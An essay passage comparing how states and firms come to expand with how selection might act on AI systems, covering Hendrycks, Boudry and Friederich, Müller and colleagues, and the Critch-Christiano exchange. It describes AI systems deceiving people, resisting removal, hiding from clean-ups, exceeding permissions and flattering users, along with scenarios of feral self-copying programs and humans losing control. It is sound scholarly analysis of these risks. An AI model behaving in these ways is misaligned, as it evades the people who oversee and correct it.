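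John Mearsheimer drew a more aggressive conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Like Waltz, he assumed that states want to survive and that nobody rules over them. He also assumed that great powers can hurt one another and that none can be certain what another intends, now or in twenty years. He argued that a rational great power should therefore gain as much power as it can without excessive losses, because the safest position is to dominate its region. He thought oceans make it almost impossible to dominate the world.

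Both arguments start from the modest goal of survival but differ on how much expansion it requires. In Mearsheimer's account, great powers expand mainly because they know they might someday face a hostile neighbour, even if they don't face one now. Like Shulman's settlers in space, they take territory early because others could take it later.

Mearsheimer pointed out that the attacker won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, or about 60 per cent. This shows that aggression sometimes succeeds, but a state can win a war without expanding. Governments also presumably start wars they expect to win, so comparing attackers with defenders cannot show what would happen to a typical state that became more aggressive.

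Most of the largest bids for dominance failed. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all provoked coalitions that defeated them. The United States is the exception, and the only country Mearsheimer counts as having dominated its region in modern times. One success and four failures fit Waltz's theory somewhat better, but five cases can't settle much, particularly since the United States had weak neighbours and an ocean on each side.

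### Which states died

Tanisha Fazal assembled a larger set of cases. She defined *state death* as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, and revised the standard list of states, which had left out many outside Europe. By her count in *State Death* (2007), 66 of the 207 states that had existed since 1816 had died, about three-quarters of them by violence. Most of the other deaths were mergers or breakups. Some of the dead states, such as Poland, were later restored.

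The states at greatest risk were *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals. Each rival may be content to leave the buffer alone, but each fears that the other will take it first, and neither can make a promise that the other trusts. Poland was divided up by its neighbours in the eighteenth century, when it lay between Prussia, Russia and Austria, and again in 1939, when it lay between Germany and the Soviet Union. A buffer can survive if the rivals find a way to restrain themselves. Siam kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to respect the central part of the country.

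These deaths involve real displacement, since one state gained territory that another lost. But a government can't easily change its state's location, and location is not a disposition to expand. If states die mainly because of where they are, their deaths do little to favour one kind of foreign policy over another. And when a state seizes a buffer to keep its rival from taking it, the growth is reactive, even though the resulting map looks as it would if aggressive states had outcompeted peaceful ones.

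Fazal's data therefore only partly support each theory. States died often enough before 1945 for Waltz's emphasis on survival to make sense, and for the rival states in Mearsheimer's theory to have good reason to fear each other. But some states were in more danger than others, and a theory about what every state must do under anarchy cannot explain why Belgium or Poland had more to fear than Portugal.

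States disappeared much less often after 1945. In a 2022 article, Fazal wrote that from 1816 to 1945 a state had disappeared about once every three years. At that rate, about 27 more would have disappeared over the following eighty years, even without allowing for the much larger number of states. Far fewer did, and very few of those were conquered. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an international coalition drove it out within seven months.

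Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed with its power. The norm resembles the ownership rule in the hawk-dove game, except that outsiders help to enforce it. Powerful states still interfered with weaker ones, but they more often replaced the government and left the borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. States nearly stopped expanding their territory, but they may have kept expanding their influence over other countries' policies by other means.

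The number of states fell for part of the nineteenth century, when Germany and Italy unified and European empires conquered much of Africa and Asia, and then rose sharply. The United Nations began with 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Most of the new members came from the breakup of empires, and many have armies that could not stop a determined neighbour. If competition always favoured expanding states, the number should have kept falling as the larger ones absorbed the rest.

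### Whether conquest has returned

Conquest of whole states became rare, but Dan Altman's 2020 study of conquest attempts since 1945 found that attempts to take part of a state remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Governments increasingly seized small places, often with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hoped that the owner would not go to war over them. Altman concluded that states are restrained in practice from aggression likely to lead to war, rather than from taking territory as such. Fazal's measure of state death does not count these seizures, because a state that loses an island or a province still controls its own foreign policy.

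Russia's actions in Ukraine are harder to fit into that pattern. It annexed Crimea in 2014 with little fighting. In 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion, tried to take Kyiv and declared that it had annexed four more regions. By 2025 it occupied about a fifth of Ukraine, but Ukraine survived as a state. In October 2022, 143 countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly to condemn the annexations. In February 2025, 93 supported a resolution that affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the United States voted against it. The two resolutions had different texts, so the votes don't show precisely how opinion changed, but the change in the US position was important in itself.

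Fazal argued in 2022 that the war would test the norm, and in 2025 she warned that a peace settlement could make conquest normal again. This could happen if Russia keeps the territory it took. Other governments may conclude that conquest works and imitate it, and their neighbours may arm or seize defensible ground in anticipation. Neither response requires any state to be eliminated, so expansion could become much more common within a decade, far faster than selection among states could spread it.

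So far, the evidence that restraint has weakened is clearer than the evidence of a return to the world before 1945. Russia's attempt to expand has also brought it extremely heavy losses, and other governments could learn from those losses as easily as from its gains.

### What history leaves open

Historians cannot apply the fixed-rule test to the past, but they have partial substitutes. If selection among states explained expansion, the states most inclined to expand at the start should have survived more often, even after allowing for their size and location. If imitation explained it, governments should change policy soon after a rival's success. If anticipation explained it, they should change policy when a threat becomes likely, before any rival has gained anything. The spread of the Prussian general staff fits imitation, and the division of buffer states fits anticipation. Selection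 is the hardest to detect, because each major war eliminates only a few states and often changes the survivors' policies.

The small number of cases also makes it hard to identify causes. The fall in conquest after 1945 is too large to be chance, but several possible causes arrived together, including nuclear weapons, American predominance, the United Nations and, somewhat later, the end of the colonial empires. Adding more states to the data doesn't help much, since they all went through the same change at the same time.

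Researchers can compare thousands of firm closures, but they have to decide what counts as one. Suppose a large brewery buys a small one, keeps its plant open and adopts its recipes. A register of companies records a closure. A survey of plants records no change, even though the small brewery's methods now cover a larger share of the market. The owner who sold may have achieved exactly her original goal. German unification raises similar questions. Bavaria lost control of its foreign policy in 1871 but kept its king, and it still exists as a region with its own government.

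Laws decide part of the outcome. Competition authorities can block a merger that would let one firm absorb the rest, and bankruptcy courts can keep a failing firm alive or divide it among its creditors. Limited liability lets investors back a company without risking their homes, which makes bold expansion more attractive. Rules against conquest let a country with no army last longer than a well-armed one did a century earlier. Firms and states also help write these rules. A company that has grown large can lobby for rules that protect large companies, and a victorious alliance can design the institutions that decide which borders count. When that happens, a finding that large firms or powerful states survive best may reflect the effect of past expansion on the rules as well as the effect of the rules on expansion.

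## The dispute over selection among AI systems

Developers choose which AI models to train further and release, businesses choose which ones to install, and users choose which ones to talk to. The main writers agree that these choices meet the minimal definition of selection. They disagree about which traits the choices favour and how much it matters that humans do the choosing.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish systems

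Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They vary because customers with different needs, such as hospitals, armies and advertising agencies, will each adapt a general model to their own work. They resemble their predecessors because developers copy and modify earlier versions, and even a model trained from scratch reuses existing architectures, datasets and training environments. They differ in fitness because people adopt some systems more widely than others. Hendrycks concludes that only the strength of selection is in doubt. He expects selection to be strong if there are many different systems, if they change quickly, and if companies or countries compete hard.

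Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is a program that takes an accountant's job. This definition is so wide that almost any technology that replaces people would qualify, which makes part of the conclusion easy to reach. The more worrying claim is that the winners will deceive people, resist removal and seek power.

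One argument for that claim is that an agent with fewer constraints has more options. Suppose one business tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, as well as a few profitable things that are illegal. Whether its type spreads depends on enforcement. If agents of the second type win 5 per cent more customers a year than law-abiding agents do, but regulators catch and shut down one in 50 each year, the type still gains about 3 per cent a year on its rivals. If regulators catch one in ten, it falls behind by more than 5 per cent a year. Hendrycks expects enforcement to weaken as AI systems get better at hiding what they do.

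In another argument, which doesn't depend on agents breaking rules, Hendrycks compares an agent that its owner can easily switch off with one so tied into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Suppose 5 per cent of agents start out hard to remove, and businesses replace a tenth of these each year but half of the others. If businesses fill each vacancy with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving agent, hard-to-remove agents make up half of the total after five years. If they instead buy replacements from a designer whose products are always 5 per cent hard to remove, that share levels off at about 21 per cent. No business wants the trait in either case, but it spreads much further when businesses copy surviving agents, because the copies inherit it.

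Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might make AI systems cooperative, as it has made vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. He thinks the mechanisms that usually produce cooperation would mostly leave humans out. Returning favours makes sense only while humans have something to offer. A tendency to help relatives would lead AI systems to help one another, since they have far more in common with each other than with people. Competition between groups rewards cooperation inside each group, but a group of only AI systems would outdo a mixed one once the human members had nothing to add.

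Selfishness in this sense doesn't always lead an individual to accumulate power. Hendrycks concedes that an agent may spread its information better by giving up resources to make other agents, or even by sacrificing itself for them. He notes that elephants evolve to be much smaller where they have no predators. He also doubts that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in the literature on AI risk, would do well among rivals without that obsession. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect expansion in lineages than in their members, much as small programs in Tierra could hold more memory in total while each held less.

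Hendrycks argues that competition leaves people little choice about which AI systems to select, in reply to the objection that they can choose systems that behave well. He imagines wartime leaders who believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI systems if they give them more autonomy, but will certainly lose the war if they don't, because the enemy is giving its own systems more autonomy. They may well accept the risk. A company that refuses to build a ruthless agent may lose its customers to one that does. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against it. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here, and regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection.

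That reply combines two processes. The wartime leaders change their policy in response to the enemy. Customers who leave a scrupulous company for a ruthless one select between companies whose policies stay the same. Both processes could fill the world with riskier AI systems, but an agreement between the two sides could stop the first almost at once, while the second would continue until something changed what customers reward.

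### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this settles very little. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes in design tend to have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals and plants are close to fully Darwinian. Empires that grow at different rates without reproducing are marginal cases, as are computer viruses that copy themselves without varying.

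Animals vary through mutation and the mixing of their parents' genes, mostly in small steps, whereas engineers can replace an AI system's whole design at once, with some idea of what the change will do. Boudry and Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not specify whether variation in AI systems will come from copying errors or deliberate changes, or whether the changes will be small or large.

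Developers also borrow from each other. Animals inherit nearly all their features from their parents, but a good idea in one company's model can soon appear in a competitor's. Boudry and Friederich call this horizontal transmission, and argue that natural selection weakens as lines of descent become tangled. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer. Microsoft issued its final version in 2022 and moved users to Edge, a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft kept its place in the market while Chrome's code spread into a rival's product, so the outcome looks different depending on whether one counts companies or code.

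Horizontal copying can also speed up evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from different lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Copying can do this even as it weakens selection among whole systems, because it lets individual components spread faster. A component that made agents acquire more computing power, or one that made them easier to shut down, could reach every major developer within a year without any of them going out of business.

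Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people do the selecting. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Those dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet they have become less selfish in the ordinary sense. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he uses the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI but bases his predictions on blind selection, in which nobody controls who reproduces.

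This criticism seems right. Lewontin's conditions can't show that selfish systems will win, or that growing ones will. Hendrycks's point about constrained choices could fill the gap, but only if competition rewards selfishness more than it rewards giving customers what they want. Boudry and Friederich think that even ruthless markets need not reward selfishness more, and compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation. Hendrycks also uses aviation, but credits the American regulator, under which deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. If he is right about the cause, aviation shows that rules can change which designs succeed, not that markets favour safe designs on their own.

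Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Both would count as domesticated because humans control their reproduction.

Domestication does not prevent expansion either. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of mammals. Cattle and sheep expanded because people found them useful and cleared land for them, so the animals did not have to fight wild animals for it. A helpful and obedient AI model could expand in the same way if its popularity led companies to build data centres for it. It would then have more chips and electricity than its rivals without ever having tried to get them. Resolving the dispute over selfishness would therefore leave much of the question of expansion open.

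Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfishness and dominance would be real dangers if blind selection took over among AI systems. This could happen if the systems had "gone feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, and if the copies also varied. But even then, systems intelligent enough to understand the process might plan their own evolution, so selection might not be blind.

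### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, available in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, success depends on an open environment, and human control erodes. The researchers expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and manipulation even among very simple systems, as happened in Tierra.

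The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that such systems would not have to be as intelligent as humans to be dangerous. It gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It also presents a version of the argument from competition. Humans and AI systems need some of the same resources, so an AI system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. That conclusion assumes that the copying continues until those resources run short. A population that stopped growing earlier, for lack of specialised chips for example, might never pose that threat.

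Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large ears, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are good evidence that ability does not by itself create a drive to escape, but weaker evidence about agents that write software and use online accounts, because a better chess move gives a program no way to prevent its own removal.

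Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue program are running, and ten of them are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones. About ten ordinary copies and five hidden ones survive, so the hidden copies have gone from 1 per cent of the population to about a third. After a second such clean-up, they make up 96 per cent. But because each clean-up removes half of the hidden copies, repeated clean-ups will eventually eliminate them unless their number at least doubles in between.

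If AI systems ever go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins for good. Virus writers and security companies have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The parasite comparison is weaker, because most parasites need living hosts, whereas a self-copying program needs computers and electricity. It would depend on humans only as long as humans kept those running. Boudry acknowledges that prehistoric humans drove several large animals to extinction, but thinks feral AI systems would face domesticated ones that help humans fight back.

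The two sides also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests the results. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of having descendants depends mainly on its scores on two sets of programming problems that humans chose. By the PNAS paper's own definition, this is a breeder scenario, because people still decide what the agents are selected for even though the machine automates the variation.

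### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and pass it on, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders, who often chose without a plan. He adds that breeders with different aims should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type.

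Whether AI systems converge depends on what their breeders' aims have in common. Suppose a hospital, a trading firm and a games studio select agents for different skills, but each prefers an agent that finishes long tasks without asking for permission. Their other preferences differ, but the shared one makes every lineage more independent. The same reasoning can support Boudry. Dog breeders wanted different sizes and coats, but most preferred a dog that didn't bite its owner, so dogs became tamer. Estimating where decentralised selection will lead requires evidence about these shared preferences, and neither side offers much.

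Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry that online platforms will select for engagement even if developers select for obedience. Boudry compares the resulting AI systems to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive for profit. He attributes the harm to human intentions and thinks that calling the product selfish would add nothing. This may settle who is responsible, but it doesn't explain why some products spread more than others. Cigarettes reached a billion people because they were hard to give up, and an AI companion could spread for the same reason.

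### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary, which the same journal published in July with a response from the three original authors. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thought they had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that uncertainty about catastrophic risks is itself a reason to act early. They pointed out that they and Hendrycks had reached similar judgements from different backgrounds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because their paper draws on Hendrycks's.

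Their most substantial point is that breeders can't select against a trait they haven't seen. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then handles 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. If several models pass the test, developers will probably choose the most capable one.

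Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, improving dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. That is a fair reply to the idea that opaque systems can't be domesticated. But overlooking a fault in a model is riskier than overlooking a bad temper in one puppy, because the fault may appear in millions of conversations at once.

Müller and colleagues also argued that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with variation. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate people who do. He writes that a deceiver in biology gains something that affects its survival or reproduction, and he sees no such gain for a language model after release. Developers also retrain models that deceive, which selects against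 the trait.

Boudry's point about stakes holds only if a model's behaviour has no effect on what developers do next. If developers train the model's successor on customers' ratings, and customers rate confident but false answers highly, then misleading people affects which behaviour gets passed on. This doesn't depend on the model being aware of the process or caring about it, just as a moth can be camouflaged without knowing that its wings look like bark.

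Both sides agree that current AI systems still depend on humans for most of their reproduction, although researchers have shown that some can copy themselves. Boudry also agrees with the other side on one policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

### Measurable thresholds

A ban of this kind needs a way to tell when a system has become capable of evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties:

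- Replication: whether the system can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Heredity: whether prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist from one version to the next.
- Variation: whether the system can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself.
- Selection: whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales or the evasion of controls determine which versions continue.
- Access: whether the system can use browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

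They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories, tools and trained components came from. Developers could not release an agent that was able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would also have to be able to revoke each variant, and would have to test in advance that it still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions.

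The proposal is more useful than a general label such as "feral", because a system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an agent that rewrites its own memory but can't start a copy has variation and heredity without replication. But most of the proposed thresholds are yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't specify how much replication or variation would be too much. The assessment would show only that a system can evolve. To predict whether it will evolve towards expansion, an assessor would also have to know which versions the rewards or sales favour.

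### Three decisions by developers and users

Recent decisions by AI companies give some evidence about what people select for in practice. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. The developer itself selected against a trait that Hendrycks expects competition to favour. The decision supports Boudry, particularly because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model.

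It is less clear whether the decision will affect later models. A breeder who bars a biting dog from shows but still breeds from it hasn't selected against biting. OpenAI could likewise reuse the shelved model's weights, data or training methods in a successor, which might or might not have the same fault. The case also lends some support to Müller and colleagues, since the fault appeared in a model that had always been under human control. The persistence that helps an agent finish a long task might also lead it to exceed its permissions. If so, selection for useful agents would keep bringing the problem back.

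In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Hendrycks's claim that competition constrains the people who are supposed to select. But nobody had removed a cautious company or replaced it with a bolder one. Anthropic changed its own rule with its rivals in mind, so by the fixed-rule test the change was reactive.

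If Anthropic had kept the pledge, paused, and lost its customers to companies that didn't pause, that would have been selection among developers. A company's policy also helps determine which AI models have successors, even though the models don't inherit the policy. A model that the old pledge would have held back can now reach customers, earn money and become the basis for the next model.

Users had more influence over the fate of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people valued for its warmth. In August 2025, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would become attached to charming AI systems and react with outrage to the idea of destroying them. The protest shows that such attachment can help a model survive, at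 least for a time. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Users' preferences can also shape a model's behaviour, as an earlier episode shows. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users' approval had favoured a trait that the developer didn't want, much as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry feared. The developer then removed it, as Boudry would expect. It could do so quickly because the flattery was obvious, but subtler manipulation might take longer to remove.

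GPT-4o's warmth may have outlasted the model. After the protest in August, OpenAI said it would make GPT-5 warmer and friendlier. If users' attachment to GPT-4o led the company to give GPT-5 a similar manner, the trait passed to GPT-5 even though GPT-4o itself gained only six months. Outsiders can't tell how much of that manner came from GPT-4o's training data, how much from new training and how much from a changed prompt. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help them find out.

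## Whether the population or the single system explains the growth

Even complete lineage records, which would show where an AI model got each of its traits, would not settle whether it grows because of the competition around it or because of its own rule. Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar question since the 1980s, and much of their dispute is over what selection is supposed to explain.

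### Sober's classroom

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. That explanation would depend on Sam's lessons, or on whoever read to him at home. If the school had admitted everybody, Sam would read just as well, but some of his classmates would read below third-grade level.

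Sober thought natural selection had the same limit. It can explain why most members of a population have a trait, but not why a particular member has it. Selection explains why growers come to occupy nearly all of the 1,000 places in the full world. Any one grower grows because it follows the rule it copied from its parent, and a lone grower among 999 holders follows the same rule.

Karen Neander objected that selection in the classroom happens only once, whereas evolution builds on its earlier results. Suppose each grower makes a copy every 20 periods on average, and one copy in 10,000 contains an error that doubles its growth rate. Ten growers produce such a copy about once every 20,000 periods, while 1,000 growers produce one about every 200. Selection has made a fast grower far more likely to appear by multiplying the ordinary ones. Selection therefore seems to help explain the fast grower's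 rule as well as its later success.

Sober replied in 1995 with an example, which Helgeson (2015) reconstructs in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*. One organism survives and has an offspring with a certain trait. If selection had favoured a different trait, another organism would have survived and had another offspring. Selection may explain why the first offspring exists and the second does not, but it cannot explain why the first has its trait rather than the other one, because the first would not have existed if selection had favoured the other trait. Likewise, if ordinary growers had not spread earlier, the fast grower would probably not have existed, even as a slow grower.

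Neander's argument is enough to explain why there are fast growers. Sober's narrower claim depends on what counts as the same individual, and Helgeson argues that Sober's critics need to answer that question as much as Sober does. In Helgeson's example, he took the subway one morning and got to work at 9:00. If he had walked, he would have arrived at about 9:30, and the late person would clearly still be Helgeson, because both versions share his whole life up to that morning. If he had died in the night and his colleague Charlotte had come in at 9:30, nobody would say that Helgeson was late.

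Two evolutionary histories that diverge generations before an organism is born share no part of that organism's life. Sober's defenders usually appeal to *origin essentialism*, the view that an organism could not have had different parents. According to Helgeson, their opponents have not yet worked out a rule under which organisms from the two histories would be the same individual.

Bence Nanay argued that Sober had ignored the limits on environmental resources. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, replied that this objection does not address Sober's claim, which is about the same individual having different traits. The reply seems fair, but scarce resources matter more to a question about growth, because the resources a system holds can change during its life even if its rule does not.

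Suppose a town has two bakeries, and one goes bankrupt. The other doubles its sales. It is the same bakery as before, and it would have stayed small if its rival had survived, so selection helps explain why this particular bakery is large. Selection doesn't explain why the owner was willing to bake more bread when the customers came. An owner who wanted only a small shop would have baked the same amount as before and turned the extra customers away.

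### Critch's processes

In Sober's classroom the children are fixed, and the question is what happens to each of them. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, examines processes whose outcome hardly depends on which individuals take part. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps.

Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the route, but who is in front may change. Critch remarked that someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that person to leave the group.

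His main example is the "production web", a story in which companies automate until people lose control of the economy. Software that can recommend business decisions gradually replaces managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading with one another and no longer need anyone outside their network. Their output is cheap and plentiful, so regulators struggle to show that the companies have done any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

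Critch told the story in three ways. In one version, managers lose their jobs before engineers, and in another, engineers lose theirs first. In the third, some banks automate to keep up, whereas in the original, companies bypass banks by using digital currencies. People die out in every version. Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement is not evidence that a real economy would end the same way. The stories illustrate what it would mean for a process to be robust, but they don't establish whether this process is.

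Critch explained the robustness by describing competitive pressure as a control loop. If one company is slow to automate, faster companies take over its business, and production keeps speeding up, much as a room warms up again after someone closes the window. The process does not want to automate anything, and Critch advised against treating it as an agent.

The loop combines reactive growth with selection. A company reacts when it buys the software because its competitors have, and selection occurs when a company keeps its human managers and loses its customers. Both also happen among countries in the third version, where some loosen their regulations to keep up and those that don't become less important. Critch's term covers both because it describes the tendency of the whole process rather than how each member contributes to it.

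Critch compared the two ways of explaining such an outcome to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. But focusing on the agents suggests giving every one of them strong preferences against pushing humans aside, while focusing on the process suggests reducing the competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thought both approaches were valuable, but acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

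To see the difference, suppose ten companies each review their AI system's decisions every week. A company that drops its reviews gains 3, but the resulting risk lowers every company's payoff by 1, including its own. Any company therefore gains a net 2 by dropping its reviews, whatever the others do. If all ten do so, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7. If an activist then persuades one company to restore its reviews, that company ends up with −9 and the others with −6. An enforceable agreement among all ten to keep reviews would bring each back to 0.

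### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Critch's post that competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why their owners would stop benefiting. A company whose AI system does what its shareholders want can automate fully, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently, then give the proceeds to the shareholders. If it does not, Christiano argued, the AI system was probably never properly aligned with them. This argument is close to his strategy-stealing assumption, with companies in place of groups of humans.

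He also thought that spending something on human welfare would be a very small handicap. He estimated that if the average savings rate is 99 per cent and one person saves only 95 per cent, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the share falls by only about 31 per cent, and the person ends up almost 6,900 times as rich as before.

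Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can erode it. In his account, an automated chief executive starts out meeting the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may even warn the directors that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping these meetings, and Critch attributed the result mainly to the boards' failure to bargain their way to an agreement.

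Christiano replied that an AI system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the directors want is a standard example of misalignment. The two were partly using the word differently, but they also had a practical disagreement about how much supervision a system needs. If AI systems stay faithful to their owners without frequent checks, a company loses little by employing a faithful one, and competition gives it little reason to stop. If they need constant checking, the companies that check least will be the fastest.

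Critch also suggested that the parts of each company or country devoted to production might work together better than the people they serve, because their aims are simpler. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese competitor would lose out to American firms that charged for theirs, and that a company selected for its own profit has no particular reason to help production elsewhere. Critch's example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less does not fully answer this strong objection, since companies with other goals could make the same deal.

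Another difficulty, raised by Carl Shulman, is that a few governments have enough power over companies and smaller countries to force a slowdown, and honest AI advisers would tell them if they were heading for extinction. He thought this would make an agreement more likely than one among thousands of company boards. Critch was less confident, and put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10 per cent or higher, compared with about 3 per cent at most for a single power taking over the world.

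Both men accepted that competition would lead companies to produce and reinvest a great deal, but they disagreed about whether anyone would still benefit from the growth. That can't be settled from the growth alone, because two companies could expand at the same rate and hold the same amount of equipment until one of them paid a dividend.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions benefit people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over this work, companies and governments lose one of their main reasons to treat people well, even if no AI system tries to seize power. For example, a government that raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason not to drive its workers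 away, but much less reason if that share falls to 5 per cent.

The shareholders in Christiano's picture can collect the proceeds only as long as courts and police enforce their claims, and the government that runs those courts is also under competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues stressed that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can spread to the others. For example, an automated company could spend its profits on lobbying for weaker shareholder rights.

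The argument explains how growth that used to depend on human welfare could continue without it, but not why the institutions grow. It also doesn't show that people will fail to protect themselves while they still have influence. Many governments already support pensioners who no longer work, though pensioners can vote and the workers who pay for them expect pensions of their own.

### The population as a steering system

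Flint's definition can be used to examine the population-level explanation without treating the population as an agent. *The ground of optimization*, the essay in which he proposed it, treats a building crew, its materials and its site as a single system, and briefly refers to life on Earth as an optimizing system. Neither Flint nor Critch tested the definition on a population of growers and holders, so applying it to one below is an inference from their work.

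With the 990 holders and 10 growers in unlimited space, growth of 5 per cent a period brings the growers level with the holders after about 94 periods. If the target set is all states in which growers make up at least half of the total, the basin of attraction includes every mix with at least one grower. One can test robustness by disturbing the population at the start and recalculating.

| Disturbance | Periods until growers hold half |
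|---|---|
| None | 94 |
| Remove half the growers | 108 |
| Double the number of holders | 108 |
| Turn nine of the ten growers into holders | 142 |
| Remove all the growers, but each period one holder in 100,000 turns into a grower by accident | About 240 |
| Remove all the growers and prevent new ones | Never |
| Remove 5 per cent of the growers every period | Never |

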